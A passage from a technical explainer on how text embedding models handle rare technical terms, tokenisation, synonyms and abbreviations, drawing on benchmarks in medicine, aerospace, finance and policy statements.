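Shared words do usually signal shared meaning, however, as the ratings of Abdalla and colleagues showed, and Dumpala and colleagues acknowledge that simple overlap measures estimate similarity reasonably well on the standard datasets. A model that ignored shared words would lose good evidence. PAWS, the name triplets and SugarCrepe++ all select cases where this evidence is misleading, so their error rates do not apply to ordinary text. Success rates also do not distinguish narrow misses from wide ones.

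Newer models also do better in some respects. Google's model was the only one of the 19 to get the bird story right, and embedding models with 8 and 12 billion parameters had almost no trouble with CounterFact. But the larger models still confuse open boxes with closed ones. This matters more when a collection contains many sentences that look alike, and a file of reports about inlet and outlet valves has far more of them than a random sample of sentences from the web.

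## What happens to a technical term the model hardly knows?

Nephrocalcinosis is a build-up of calcium in the kidneys. Medical students can often work out such a word from its parts: "nephro" refers to the kidney, "calcin" to calcium deposits and "osis" to a disease. *Biomedical Language Models are Robust to Sub-optimal Tokenization* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Sun and Su, 2023) shows that BERT's tokeniser instead splits the word into ne-ph-ro-cal-cino-sis.

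BERT has to split a rare technical term into pieces because its vocabulary contains only 30,522 tokens. A word in the vocabulary gets a single token. The tokeniser splits any other word from left to right, each time taking the longest piece in the vocabulary. The vocabulary was built by counting common letter strings in general text, so the breaks often fall inside a meaningful part of the word. For example, "nephropathy" becomes ne-ph-rop-athy, which splits the ending "pathy" (disease).

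### From pieces to a score

Each piece has a starting vector that depends on all the words containing it in BERT's training data. "Ne" and "ph" occur in many words unrelated to kidneys, so their starting vectors carry little information about kidneys. BERT's layers then add context, and the resulting vectors can reflect that "ne", "ph" and "ro" in a row usually concern the kidneys, if the training data contained enough such words. Garí Soler, Labeau and Clavel (2024), in *The Impact of Word Splitting on the Semantic Content*, found that BERT's similarity scores for most kinds of split words start worse than those for whole words but improve faster from layer to layer.

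Pooling then counts every piece as a token. If "the", "scan" and "showed" are one token each and "nephrocalcinosis" is split into six, the embedding of "The scan showed nephrocalcinosis" is the average of nine vectors. Two thirds of them come from the rare term, whether or not they represent it well.

Shared pieces also raise the score. "Nephroblastoma", a kidney cancer, becomes ne-ph-ro-bla-sto-ma and has three of its six pieces in common with "nephrocalcinosis". With the same invented numbers as in the nurse example (0.9 for a repeated token, 0.1 for an unrelated one), the cosine of the two words is

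$$\frac{3\times0.9+33\times0.1}{6\times1+30\times0.1}=\frac{6}{9}\approx0.67$$

Two six-piece words with no piece in common would get 0.40.

### Two names for one thing

The malaria drug hydroxychloroquine is also sold under the brand name Plaquenil and called HCQ on social media (Liu, Shareghi and colleagues, 2020, *Self-Alignment Pretraining for Biomedical Entity Representations*). The spelling of "Plaquenil" gives no hint that it is the same drug, so a model can place it near "hydroxychloroquine" only if its training text connected the two names.

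*DR.EHR* (2025) reports how well bge-base-en-v1.5, a general-purpose model, searches the records of individual patients. The model's score, an average of three search-quality measures including nDCG, was 86.75 out of 100 when the record used the same term as the query, 71.57 when it used a synonym and 57.15 when the match depended on an abbreviation.

Training on medical text does not remove the problem. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) compares five set-ups of biomedical encoders on 17 pairs of diagnosis names. A good encoder should place a disease closer to its colloquial name than to a similar but different disease. BioBERT and BioClinical ModernBERT each got only 8 of 24 comparisons right, fewer than the 12 expected from guessing, because they placed some colloquial names far from the medical ones. The best set-up, based on CODER, gave all four colloquial pairs a cosine above 0.85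 but did not fully separate them from the pairs of different diseases.

### Different things with similar names or contexts

Hypothyroidism is an underactive thyroid gland, and hyperthyroidism is an overactive one. The words look almost the same and appear in similar sentences, but the conditions need opposite treatments.

Embedding models learn meaning largely from context. *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) points out that opposites such as "hot" and "cold", or members of one category such as "cat" and "dog", can look as close as true synonyms because they appear in similar contexts. *Domain-Specific Text Embedding Models for Entity Resolution* (2026) adds that these models are trained mainly to recognise related text, whereas matching records requires recognising when two records refer to the same thing.

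*Monitoring Transformative Technological Convergence Through LLM-Extracted Semantic Entity Triple Graphs* (2025) tests four models, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, all-mpnet-base-v2, SPECTER and EmbeddingGemma-300m, on hand-picked pairs of scientific terms. The researchers could not get any of the four to accept the synonyms without also accepting some pairs of distinct terms. They compared spellings instead, partly because that took less computation.

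A model trained on medical text may do better but still be unreliable. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) reports choosing a medical version of EmbeddingGemma over all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and all-mpnet-base-v2 after comparing them on example pairs. It still cautions that embeddings may give a high similarity score to "No evidence of tumour" and "Evidence of tumour".

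Similar spelling on its own seems less harmful. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues studied how PubMedBERT, a version of BERT trained from scratch on medical papers, handles "epicarditis", an inflammation of the heart's outer layer. The tokeniser splits the word into epic-ardi-tis. When they averaged the starting vectors of these pieces, the first neighbour they list was "epicardiectomy", an operation. After the model's layers processed the word, its five nearest neighbours were all inflammations of the heart or its surroundings, although the tokeniser splits most of them differently. *Llettuce* (2024) reports that the general-purpose model BGE-small-en-v1.5 also kept some medical terms with similar spellings but unrelated meanings far apart. Both results rest on a handful of examples.

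### An everyday word with a special sense

"Mixed", as in the headline about Chinese stocks, is a common word, so a tokeniser doesn't need to split it. It is difficult for the model because its market sense is rare in general text.

A simplified calculation shows the effect. Suppose that the starting vector of "mixed" is a weighted average of an everyday sense and a market sense, which have length 1 and are at right angles. If *p* is the share of everyday uses in the training text, the cosine between the word's vector and the market sense is

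$$\frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p^2+(1-p)^2}}$$

With *p* = 0.9, this is only 0.11, compared with 0.99 for the everyday sense. The layers then have to move the vector towards the market sense, using context words such as "stocks" and "close".

Garí Soler and colleagues measured how well BERT distinguishes word senses in general English. In their test, two sentences contain the same word, and a simple classifier predicts from the cosine of the word's two vectors whether the sense is the same. It was right 70% of the time for words that BERT represents as a single token. For words split into several tokens, it recognised only 18 of 97 pairs with different senses, because BERT gives higher similarities to pairs of split words and the classifier's threshold was set using whole words. Its accuracy for split words was 57% on an equal number of same-sense and different-sense pairs. CharacterBERT, which builds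 each word's vector from its letters, reached 66% on the same pairs.

An everyday word with a specialist sense is usually a single token in BERT, so the 70% figure is more relevant. But the test did not cover jargon, and specialist senses that were rare in BERT's training data are probably harder for it.

### An abbreviation with several expansions

"MS" can stand for multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis (a narrowed heart valve) or mass spectrometry, which are unrelated. If an abbreviation has *k* equally common meanings whose vectors are at right angles to one another, its averaged vector has a cosine of 1/√*k* with each, which is 0.71 for two meanings and 0.5 for four. In practice one meaning usually dominates the training text, and the averaged vector has a much lower cosine with the others.

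A full sentence may make clear what an abbreviation stands for, as in "MS of the mitral valve". But a search query or table entry is often just the abbreviation, and then no model can determine which expansion the writer meant.

The score of 57.15 for bge-base-en-v1.5 shows how much more weakly the model links an abbreviation to its full form than it matches identical terms, but not how often it settles on the wrong expansion. Part of the weakness comes from missing knowledge. *DR.EHR*'s smaller model beat its starting model by over 26% on abbreviations after training on medical knowledge and synthetic data.

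### Is the splitting to blame?

Words that are split into pieces are usually also rare, so a poor result for them can come from the splitting or the rarity. In *Rare Words*, Schick and Schütze (2019) had BERT complete sentences about words of different frequency. Its top answers for "A lime is a" included "lemon" and "fruit", while those for "A kumquat is a" were "noun", "horse" and "dog".

The table gives BERT-base's mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if a correct answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. Schick and Schütze counted occurrences in a Wikipedia collection of just under a billion words.

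| Occurrences of the word | Naming its category (lime: fruit) | Naming a related item (samosa: pizza) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | 0.276 | 0.147 |
| 10 to 99 | 0.327 | 0.177 |
| 100 or more | 0.416 | 0.294 |

Schick and Schütze blame the tokeniser for many of the errors. It splits "unicycle" into un-ic-y-cle, which hides both "uni" and "cycle". But BERT also completed "a salsify is a" with "cocktail" and "toilet", and "salsify", a root vegetable, has no meaningful parts for a tokeniser to preserve.

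They also replaced the pieces of each split word with a single vector, fitted to affect the surrounding words in the same way. BERT did almost as well with this vector as with the pieces, so the number of tokens is no great obstacle in itself. However, the vector copies the effect of the pieces, including their faults, so the result does not show how BERT would treat a word that had its own token from the start.

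Attentive Mimicking estimates a new vector for a rare word from its letter strings and from sentences that contain it. For words with under 10 occurrences, it raised BERT-base's score for related items from 0.147 to 0.213, but the score for categories only from 0.276 to 0.300. It made the results for frequent words worse, so its developers suggest using it only for rare ones. A follow-up, *BERTRAM* (2019), notes that the usual test sets contain few rare words, so a model can do well on them without handling such words properly.

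Garí Soler and colleagues compared words of similar frequency to separate the effect of splitting a word into pieces from the effect of its rarity. They took similarity values from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy, and averaged each word's BERT vector over ten sentences. For nouns with one meaning, the Spearman correlation between BERT's similarity scores and the WordNet values was 0.52 when both words were whole, 0.47 when one was split and 0.44 when both were. For nouns with several meanings, splitting did not lower the correlation (0.39, 0.45 and 0.41).

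Other findings from the same study don't fit a simple account of either cause. Among split nouns with one meaning, BERT did better on pairs with many pieces than on pairs with few (0.49 against 0.37). It also often did as well on the rarer half of the pairs as on the more common half, or better, possibly because rare words have fewer meanings and the ten sentences supplied useful context.

For the most direct test, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues built a tokeniser designed to split medical words into their correct parts. Its splits scored 48.5 out of 100 for agreement with those parts, compared with 19.2 for PubMedBERT's tokeniser and 16.2 for BERT's. The researchers then trained one model with the new tokeniser and another with PubMedBERT's, both on the same biomedical text of about 4 billion words.

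One of their tests was entity linking, in which the model has to match a term from a text with the right concept in a medical database. The figures are the percentages of terms for which the first choice was correct:

| Test set | PubMedBERT's tokeniser | Better tokeniser |
|---|---|---|
| NCBI (diseases) | 88.5 | 87.6 |
| BC5CDR (diseases) | 91.7 | 91.0 |
| BC5CDR (chemicals) | 95.3 | 95.4 |
| MedMentions (many kinds of concept) | 44.9 | 45.4 |

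The better splits did not consistently improve results. These test sets contain mostly frequent terms, but the two models were also about equally good at predicting hidden words of low frequency. The new tokeniser was still far from perfect, and its vocabulary was almost three times as large, which may also have affected the results.

Splitting a term badly into subword pieces matters little for a model trained on billions of words from the field. It may still harm a general-purpose model, which may have seen "nephrocalcinosis" only a few times and so has much less information for interpreting the pieces. The main problem there is probably too little exposure to the term, and splitting adds to it.

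### Terms without a sentence

Terms in lists of parts, diagnoses or keywords have no sentence around them. *Evaluating Embedding Frameworks for Scientific Domain* (Ahmed, Wu and Botev, 2025) tested several models on 566 pairs of medical terms that health professionals had rated for similarity. Word2vec, a 2013 method that learns one fixed vector per word from the words around it, reached a Pearson correlation of 0.50 with the ratings after training on 2.5 million scientific abstracts. BERT reached 0.17, and SciBERT, a version of BERT trained on scientific papers, reached 0.20.

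The comparison slightly favours word2vec, because its 0.50 excludes 189 pairs containing a word it had no vector for. But FastText, a related model that uses letter strings as well as whole words, covered all the pairs and still scored 0.48. A more serious limitation is that Ahmed and colleagues used the transformer models without further training and did not test any SBERT model. Plain BERT's poor result here is unsurprising, because it had already scored below GloVe on whole sentences before SBERT.

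In the same study, splitting words into pieces lowered word2vec's scores much more than PubMedBERT's. On the pairs that word2vec could cover, it scored 0.51 with whole words, but 0.37, 0.29 or 0.22 when trained on the same abstracts with split words, depending on the splitting method. Word2vec has no layers that could use context to reinterpret the pieces, which helps to explain the larger loss. However, the split versions could produce vectors for words outside the vocabulary, with correlations of 0.23 to 0.29.

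Models trained for similarity handle single words much better than plain BERT, but some of them need a hint. Ranjan (2025), in *One Word Is Not Enough*, put short prompts in front of the words in SimLex-999, a set of 999 word pairs with human similarity ratings. The figures are Spearman correlations:

| Model | Word alone | With the best prompt | Best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.536 | 0.576 | "word:" |
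| BGE-large-en-v1.5 | 0.568 | 0.650 | "word:" |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 0.502 | 0.671 | "meaning:" |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.286 | 0.567 | "Represent the semantic concept:" |
| voyage-3 | −0.071 | 0.587 | "Represent the semantic concept:" |

Without a prompt, voyage-3's scores for single words were no better than random, although the model handles sentences well. Ranjan suspects that single words are too unlike its training data. Part of the effect may come from the tokeniser. Adding a space before the word raised Qwen3-Embedding-8B's correlation to 0.495, because its tokeniser treats "cat" with and without a leading space as different tokens.

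The wrong prompt can make results worse, as when "Represent the semantic concept:" lowered the result for all-mpnet-base-v2 to 0.510. Ranjan also chose the best of several formats on the test words themselves, so the reported gains are slightly larger than a user should expect. SimLex-999 consists of everyday words, not technical terms. A prompt can indicate that the input is a word whose meaning matters, but it adds no information about what "nephrocalcinosis" means.

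### Training on lists of synonyms

A model can learn which technical terms mean the same thing from a dictionary of synonyms. Liu and colleagues used UMLS, a medical database with over 4 million concepts and 10 million synonyms, to make 11.8 million pairs of names for the same concept. Their method, SapBERT, trains an existing BERT model to give the names in each pair similar vectors.

The model learns little from most pairs, because names such as "hydroxychloroquine" and "hydroxychlorochin" are close from the start. In each batch, SapBERT therefore trains only on triplets in which a name of a different concept is closer to the anchor than a true synonym is, by at least a set margin. Without this selection, accuracy on one test of social media terms fell from 67.2% to 52.3%.

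With *S* for the cosine between two names, *n* for names of other concepts and *p* for synonyms, each anchor *i* adds to the loss

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\log\Big(1+\sum_{n}e^{\alpha(S_{in}-\epsilon)}\Big)+\frac{1}{\beta}\log\Big(1+\sum_{p}e^{-\beta(S_{ip}-\epsilon)}\Big)$$

The first part of the loss grows when the cosine with a different concept rises above ε, and the second grows when the cosine with a synonym falls below ε. The settings α and β control how sharply the two parts grow. Unlike the in-batch loss of all-mpnet-base-v2, this loss changes if all cosines rise by the same amount, so training gives the scores a fixed reference point.

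Liu and colleagues applied SapBERT to seven models and tested them on entity linking, again by the percentage of correct first choices. Three of the models show the pattern:

| Starting model | Disease names in papers (NCBI), before | After | Patients' own words (AskAPatient), before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 67.6 | 91.6 | 38.2 | 68.4 |
| BioBERT | 71.3 | 91.0 | 41.4 | 72.4 |
| PubMedBERT | 77.8 | 92.0 | 42.5 | 70.5 |

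BERT almost caught up with PubMedBERT in these results, even though its general vocabulary splits "nephropathy" into ne-ph-rop-athy and PubMedBERT has the word as a single token. The synonyms made up for both the poor splits and the lack of medical text. The PubMedBERT copy that Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues trained reached 88.5 on NCBI without synonyms, so they are not the only way to improve results there.

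SapBERT embeds a name without its sentence, so it cannot use context to disambiguate "MS". It also needs a database like UMLS, and many technical fields have none.

Fusco and Antognini (2023), in *Extracting Text Representations for Terms and Phrases in Technical Domains*, avoid the need for a synonym list. They first marked technical terms in 120 million sentences from scientific papers and patents, so that "machine learning" counted as one word. They then used word2vec to learn a vector for each term from its contexts, and trained a small network, CharEmb, to reproduce these vectors from the term's spelling alone, read one letter at a time. CharEmb uses no subword tokeniser and can give a vector to a term that was not in the text.

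They compared the models on 9,232 pairs of phrases from patents with human similarity ratings:

| Model | Size (MB) | Spearman × 100 |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,344 | 41.40 |
| Patent-BERT | 1,344 | 54.47 |
| Sentence-BERT, trained on inference data | 438 | 57.66 |
| CharEmb Large | 86 | 60.52 |
| CharEmb Large, without multiword terms | 86 | 45.60 |

CharEmb's lead over Sentence-BERT disappears under Pearson correlation (59.84 against 59.82), so it is fairer to call them equal in quality, though CharEmb is a fifth of the size. The original kind of SBERT model beat Patent-BERT even though it had learned similarity from ordinary sentences. Patent-BERT had seen far more of the vocabulary but had no similarity training.

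CharEmb lost 15 points when the word2vec training treated every word separately. Many technical terms are phrases made of common words, and a model can have good vectors for "machine" and "learning" but not for "machine learning".

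## How much worse are the scores on specialised text?

A passage gives a model more context than a single term does. A paragraph about a rocket motor contains many ordinary words that indicate its subject, so a model may represent the paragraph well even if its representation of "propellant" is poor. Measuring how much technical language still lowers scores would require changing only the vocabulary. Most tests in specialised fields can't do this because they compare, for example, results on financial texts with results on general ones, and the two collections also differ in tasks, labels and sentence length.

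### The same passage, with and without the term

*STELLA* (Kim, 2026), an aerospace benchmark published in January, comes closest to isolating the effect of vocabulary. Kim split 26,477 technical reports from a public NASA archive into 2.4 million passages of about 100 tokens and compiled a dictionary of technical terms. The terms are nouns that occur in at least ten passages and are rare in general text such as Wikipedia and Reddit. OpenAI's language model GPT-5 then wrote two queries for each of 500 passages. One query uses technical terms from the passage, and the other replaces them with descriptions, such as "a chemical substance that is burned to propel a rocket" for "propellant".

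Each query has one right passage, which makes nDCG@10 easy to read. If the right passage comes at rank *r*, the score for the query is

$$\frac{1}{\log_2(r+1)}$$

and it is 0 if the passage is not among the first ten. First place therefore earns 1, second place 0.63, third place 0.5 and tenth place 0.29. The table gives the averages for BM25 and seven embedding models, with the loss also as a share of the score with the term.

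| Model | Term named | Term described | Loss | Loss in % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.773 | 0.545 | 0.228 | 29 |
| Arctic-Embed-2.0-L | 0.785 | 0.558 | 0.227 | 29 |
| BGE-M3 | 0.764 | 0.492 | 0.272 | 36 |
| mE5-instruct | 0.591 | 0.361 | 0.230 | 39 |
| mGTE | 0.682 | 0.462 | 0.220 | 32 |
| SFR-Embedding-Mistral | 0.751 | 0.568 | 0.183 | 24 |
| Qwen3-Embedding | 0.779 | 0.608 | 0.171 | 22 |
| Llama-Embed-Nemotron | 0.841 | 0.735 | 0.106 | 13 |

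BM25 can't connect a description with a term, so its score of 0.545 on described terms comes entirely from other words that the query and the passage share. The four smaller embedding models, with 0.3 to 0.6 billion parameters, lose about the same share of their score as BM25 or more when a description replaces the term, although a model that recognised the descriptions should lose much less. BGE-M3 is nearly level with BM25 when the query names the term and clearly behind when it doesn't. Only Llama-Embed-Nemotron, which has 8 billion parameters, stays far ahead of BM25 on the described terms.

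Kim calls the loss a measure of lexical dependency, but even a model with perfect understanding would probably score somewhat lower on descriptions than on terms. A description is often less exact than the term and may fit several passages, only one of which counts as right. GPT-5 also built up the two queries separately, so they may differ slightly in meaning. The differences between models are more informative than the size of any one loss, since every model was tested on the same queries.

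Scores also varied with the type of question. Questions about definitions and principles were the hardest for every model, and Llama-Embed-Nemotron fell from 0.684 to 0.532 on them. On questions about procedures, BM25 almost matched Llama-Embed-Nemotron when the query named the term (0.886 against 0.888), but was far behind when the query described the term (0.609 against 0.787). Kim suggests that procedural documents repeat the same technical terms, which helps BM25 because it counts words.

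Kim attributes the lead of Llama-Embed-Nemotron to its size and to its encoder, which represents each token using the words both before and after it. The two other large models lack such an encoder and did worse. However, the three models also differ in their training data, and three models are too few to separate these causes. Size alone does not guarantee a higher score, since Arctic-Embed-2.0-L has less than a tenth of the parameters of SFR-Embedding-Mistral but a slightly higher average over both kinds of query (0.672 against 0.660).

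### How far to trust machine-written queries

GPT-5 could see the target passage when it wrote the queries. An engineer searching an archive cannot, and would probably use words that match the passage less well. The generated queries therefore tend to share more ordinary vocabulary with the right answer than real ones would, which helps BM25 in both columns. This may explain much of its respectable 0.545 without the technical terms. With real queries, BM25's score might drop more, and the embedding models might compare better with it.

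Kim kept only passages with at least five different terms from the dictionary, so they are denser in jargon than an average report, which may lower the scores. Some of the misses in the table are also probably due to flawed queries. When a language model rated samples of the queries on whether the passage alone could answer them, GPT-5's queries averaged 3.99 out of 5.

In an extension of the test, GPT-5 translated the queries into Korean, Indonesian, Thai, French, Chinese and Japanese, while the passages stayed in English. Technical terms named in a query also stayed in English, as they often do when engineers search in their own language. BGE-M3 averaged 0.655 on these mixed queries and 0.315 on the fully translated descriptions. Llama-Embed-Nemotron averaged 0.801 and 0.612, so the gap between its two scores grew from 0.106 in English to 0.189. An English term in a Thai question gives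 the model something to match directly, though the fully translated queries also contain more text that could be mistranslated.

To check the translations, Kim had the queries translated back into English and compared their embeddings with those of the originals. The average cosine similarity was at least 0.93 in every language. This is weaker evidence of accurate translation than it seems, because jina-embeddings-v3 gave a high score to two flights in opposite directions.

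Scores also fell on patient records, where bge-base-en-v1.5's search score was 17% lower when the record used a synonym instead of the query term.

### The loss in finance

The most extensive comparison of specialised and general text is in finance. *Do We Need Domain-Specific Embedding Models?* (Tang and Yang, 2024) presents FinMTEB, a financial counterpart to MTEB with 64 datasets in English and Chinese. Both benchmarks cover the same seven kinds of task, including search, classification, clustering and STS, and use the same scoring methods. The figures are averages on a scale from 0 to 100.

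| Model | MTEB | FinMTEB | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| bge-en-icl | 71.67 | 63.09 | 8.58 |
| gte-Qwen2-1.5B-instruct | 67.16 | 59.98 | 7.18 |
| e5-mistral-7b-instruct | 66.63 | 64.75 | 1.88 |
| bge-large-en-v1.5 | 64.23 | 58.95 | 5.28 |
| text-embedding-3-small | 62.26 | 61.36 | 0.90 |
| instructor-base | 59.54 | 54.79 | 4.75 |
| all-MiniLM-L12-v2 | 56.53 | 54.31 | 2.22 |

Every model scored lower on the financial benchmark, by 4.4 points on average, but the losses varied widely. The only SBERT-family model, all-MiniLM-L12-v2, lost little but came last on both benchmarks, and e5-mistral-7b-instruct overtook the two models that had been ahead of it.

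Some of these scores are unstable. A year later, *FinMTEB* (Tang and Yang, 2025) reported 63.01 for bge-large-en-v1.5 and 58.86 for instructor-base, each about 4 points higher than before, while the scores for three other models were unchanged. With the later values, bge-large-en-v1.5 loses only 1.2 points, and the average loss across the seven models falls to 3.2. The overall average gives each kind of task the same weight, so reranking, with three English datasets, counts as much as retrieval, with ten.

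The average doesn't show which tasks account for the loss. For each model and each kind of task, Tang and Yang drew 500 random samples of 50 examples from both benchmarks and calculated how much of the variation in scores came from the choice of model and how much from the choice of benchmark. In retrieval, the model accounted for about 17 times as much variation as the benchmark, but in STS the benchmark accounted for about 29 times as much as the model. So a company that wants to search financial documents has most to gain from choosing a good model, whereas similarity scores on financial sentences are poor with any of the models. However, the benchmark effect includes every difference between the two collections, and vocabulary is only one of them.

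### Did the controls remove the difficulty of the text?

Financial texts are harder to read in general. Their sentences average 26.4 tokens, against 18.2 in MTEB. A lower score could therefore reflect long sentences and difficult questions instead of unfamiliar terms. Tang and Yang tried to rule this out with four measures of difficulty:

- The error rate of GPT-4o mini, a small language model from OpenAI, when it answers each dataset's examples as questions.
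- The Gunning Fog Index, a readability formula that adds the average sentence length to the percentage of words with three or more syllables and multiplies the sum by 0.4.
- Information entropy, which is higher when a text uses many different words about equally often.
- Dependency distance, the average number of positions between words that belong together grammatically, such as a verb and its subject.

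They sorted the datasets into low, medium and high difficulty by each measure and compared the benchmarks within each group. The financial datasets always scored lower. Then they fitted a straight line for each benchmark, which predicts a model's score from the difficulty of the text:

| Measure | Line for MTEB | Line for FinMTEB |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 0.662 − 0.219*x* | 0.610 − 0.464*x* |
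| Gunning Fog Index | 0.874 − 0.028*x* | 0.698 − 0.020*x* |
| Entropy | 0.591 + 0.017*x* | 0.477 − 0.009*x* |
| Dependency distance | 1.234 − 0.270*x* | 0.936 − 0.181*x* |

Tang and Yang point out that the MTEB line always starts higher, but the starting value is the prediction for a text of zero difficulty. For dependency distance, the lines are 0.30 apart at the start but only 0.08 apart at MTEB's average distance of 2.49 and 0.04 apart at FinMTEB's average of 2.85. The gap on the readability measure also narrows as texts get harder. This comparison treats *x* as the ordinary dependency distance, although the paper describes all the variables as rescaled to run from 0 to 1. That cannot be right for dependency distance, because the MTEB line would then predict scores between 0.96 and 1.23 when the highest possible score is 1. The line makes sense if *x* is the ordinary distance.

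The error rate better supports the financial explanation. Scores differ between the benchmarks by about 0.05 on datasets where GPT-4o mini makes no mistakes, and by 0.17 on datasets where it fails half the time. The error rate is also the only measure that accounts for the task itself. However, GPT-4o mini may fail on a question because it can't interpret the financial terms, and holding its error rate constant would then remove part of the effect that the comparison is meant to measure.

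The two benchmarks still aren't equivalent, because one is labelled for whether two captions describe the same scene and the other for whether a company has changed its outlook. Readability formulas can't correct for that difference, since short, readable sentences can still be hard to label, depending on what the label means. The analysis makes it likely that financial text is harder for these models than general text of similar complexity, but it can't show how much of the difference is due to vocabulary. The aerospace test provides better evidence of vocabulary's effect because it keeps the passage unchanged.

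### Why did a bag of words win?

On financial STS, a plain bag of words beat all 14 embedding models in the results table of Tang and Yang's later paper. This is the same method that scores the canoe pair far above the bird pair. The figures below cover ten of the 15 methods on English data, using Spearman correlations for STS and nDCG@10 for retrieval.

| Model | STS | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 0.485 | 0.208 |
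| Echo | 0.438 | 0.644 |
| Fin-E5 (adapted to finance) | 0.434 | 0.711 |
| FinBERT | 0.420 | 0.110 |
| voyage-3-large | 0.415 | 0.746 |
| e5-mistral-7b-instruct | 0.380 | 0.675 |
| BERT | 0.379 | 0.021 |
| text-embedding-3-large | 0.362 | 0.711 |
| bge-large-en-v1.5 | 0.340 | 0.646 |
| AnglE-BERT | 0.308 | 0.573 |

The paper's discussion section gives bge-large-en-v1.5 an STS score of 0.669, which would put it ahead of the bag of words, but the table gives 0.340, and only that figure is consistent with the model's overall average. The bag of words seems to have kept its lead. The documentation page *FinModernBERT-embed-large-v1* reports that this newer finance model, with 395 million parameters, ranks second for STS on the FinMTEB leaderboard, behind only the bag of words.

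Tang and Yang attribute the result to the standard phrases that fill annual reports, which they think add noise to the embeddings, and to specialised terms, which they say reduce the overlap between texts. But less overlap would hurt a bag of words most. The test may measure something other than the closeness in meaning that embedding models learn, because models that were not trained to score similarity do well on it. The first token's vector from plain BERT, which did very badly on the STS Benchmark, beats bge-large-en-v1.5 here. FinBERT, a version of BERT trained on financial text, beats voyage-3-large, a strong commercial model.

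### What the financial labels reward

The English STS part of FinMTEB has two datasets, and both compare what a company wrote in one year with what it wrote in the next. Companies reuse most of their text, so a typical pair is nearly identical.

Liu, Yang and Tam (2024), in *Beyond Surface Similarity*, built one of them, FinSTS. They matched sentences from the 2018 and 2019 annual reports of large American companies and had annotators label 370 pairs by whether the meaning had shifted. A pair counts as shifted if the later sentence:

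- expresses a stronger sentiment,
- gives much more detail,
- reports as fact what the earlier one only expected, or
- adds new information.

One company, for example, is first subject to "laws and regulations" and a year later to "complex and changing laws and regulations".

Most of these shifts add words, and every added word lowers the cosine between two bags of words. In the paper's pair about laws and regulations, the sentences have 22 and 23 distinct words and share 13, which gives a cosine of 0.58. In another of its pairs, labelled as unchanged, a company says in two ways that many of its competitors are larger. Those sentences have 17 and 14 distinct words and share 13, which gives a cosine of 0.84. Word counting therefore ranks the two pairs correctly without using any knowledge of finance.

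The other dataset, FINAL, comes from Ju, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *A Compare-and-contrast Multistage Pipeline for Uncovering Financial Signals in Financial Reports*. In the reports they used, an average of 83% of tokens were the same from one year to the next. They selected candidate pairs by shared two-word sequences, then separated pairs with largely the same meaning from pairs with different meanings. In their same-meaning example, a passage on accounting policies repeats last year's text word for word, so the cosine is 1. In their different-meaning example, sales in the Americas "increased 5%" in one year and "decreased 1%" in the next, with new dollar amounts. Each sentence has 12 distinct words and 8 appear in both, so the cosine is 0.67. This cosine counts each changed number and the changed verb as a full word, whereas embedding models give most weight to the main nouns, which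 are the same.

So the labels seem to follow exact wording to a considerable extent. They can still be right, because an investor comparing two annual reports wants to know about even one changed verb, and Liu and colleagues cite research in which such changes predicted stock returns. But this task differs from recognising a paraphrase, and a bag of words can beat the embedding models at it without capturing more of the financial meaning. A fairer test would include many more pairs in which the wording changes a lot and the meaning stays the same. The bag of words would probably score lower than the embedding models on that test, as it does in financial retrieval.

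The labels also hold down the scores. FinSTS labels are yes or no, and a Spearman correlation with two-valued labels can't reach 1. If a share *p* of the pairs is unchanged and *A* is the AUC, with the unchanged pairs as the matches, the correlation is approximately

$$\rho=(2A-1)\sqrt{3p(1-p)}$$

When half the pairs are unchanged, a perfect model scores only 0.87. If FinMTEB uses the labels in this form, its STS scores cannot be compared with the scores above 0.8 that good models reach on the STS Benchmark.

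Liu and colleagues tested two SBERT-family models on the 370 labelled pairs. The AUC was 0.599 for all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and 0.626 for all-mpnet-base-v2, not much better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. By the formula, 0.626 corresponds to a correlation of at most 0.22. OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 did no better, at 0.624. The pairs are hard partly because Liu and colleagues matched the sentences by their BERT embeddings, so even the shifted pairs are ones that an encoder scores as similar. These AUCs measure how well a model detects small changes between near-copies, and are little guide to how it would rank financial sentences on different subjects.

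### How policy experts group statements

Statements about public policy contain few rare terms, but specialists still read them differently from outsiders. In May 2026, Rystrøm, Burgos-Thorsen and colleagues compared the two readings in *Grounding Text Embeddings in Stakeholder Associations*. Six experts in Denmark arranged 20 statements at a time on a canvas, placing related ones close together. They did this 14 times with statements on the responsible use of AI and the future of the welfare state. Six doctoral students who work on AI and society did the same online, in English, with descriptions of what US government agencies use AI for.

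The comparison uses triplets. For any statement, the researchers asked which of two others an expert had placed closer to it, and whether another expert or a model agreed. They converted the rate of agreement *P* into

$$\alpha=2P-1$$

so that guessing scores 0 and complete agreement scores 1. Many triplets are near ties, whose order means little. The researchers therefore calculated α again and again, each time keeping only triplets with a clearer difference in distance, and averaged the results. Where one statement was at least three times as far away as the other, the experts agreed about 90% of the time (α ≈ 0.8).

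None of the 32 embedding models agreed with the experts as well as the experts agreed with each other. The best model's α was lower than the experts' by 18.2 points on welfare, 26.9 points on responsible AI and 16.1 points on the American data. On responsible AI, two experts agreed on roughly 82% of triplets and the best model agreed with an expert on about 69%, so the 26.9-point gap in α corresponds to a gap of about 13 percentage points in the rate of agreement.

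The experts saw all 20 statements together and could adapt their arrangement to them, whereas a model gives each statement the same vector every time. To check whether this difference explains the models' disagreement with the experts, the researchers fitted a single set of positions to all the experts' arrangements. These fixed positions agreed with the experts better than the best model did, by 13.5 to 29.9 points, so fixed vectors are not the only cause. The fitted positions had an advantage because they were scored on the same arrangements they were fitted to, but that alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

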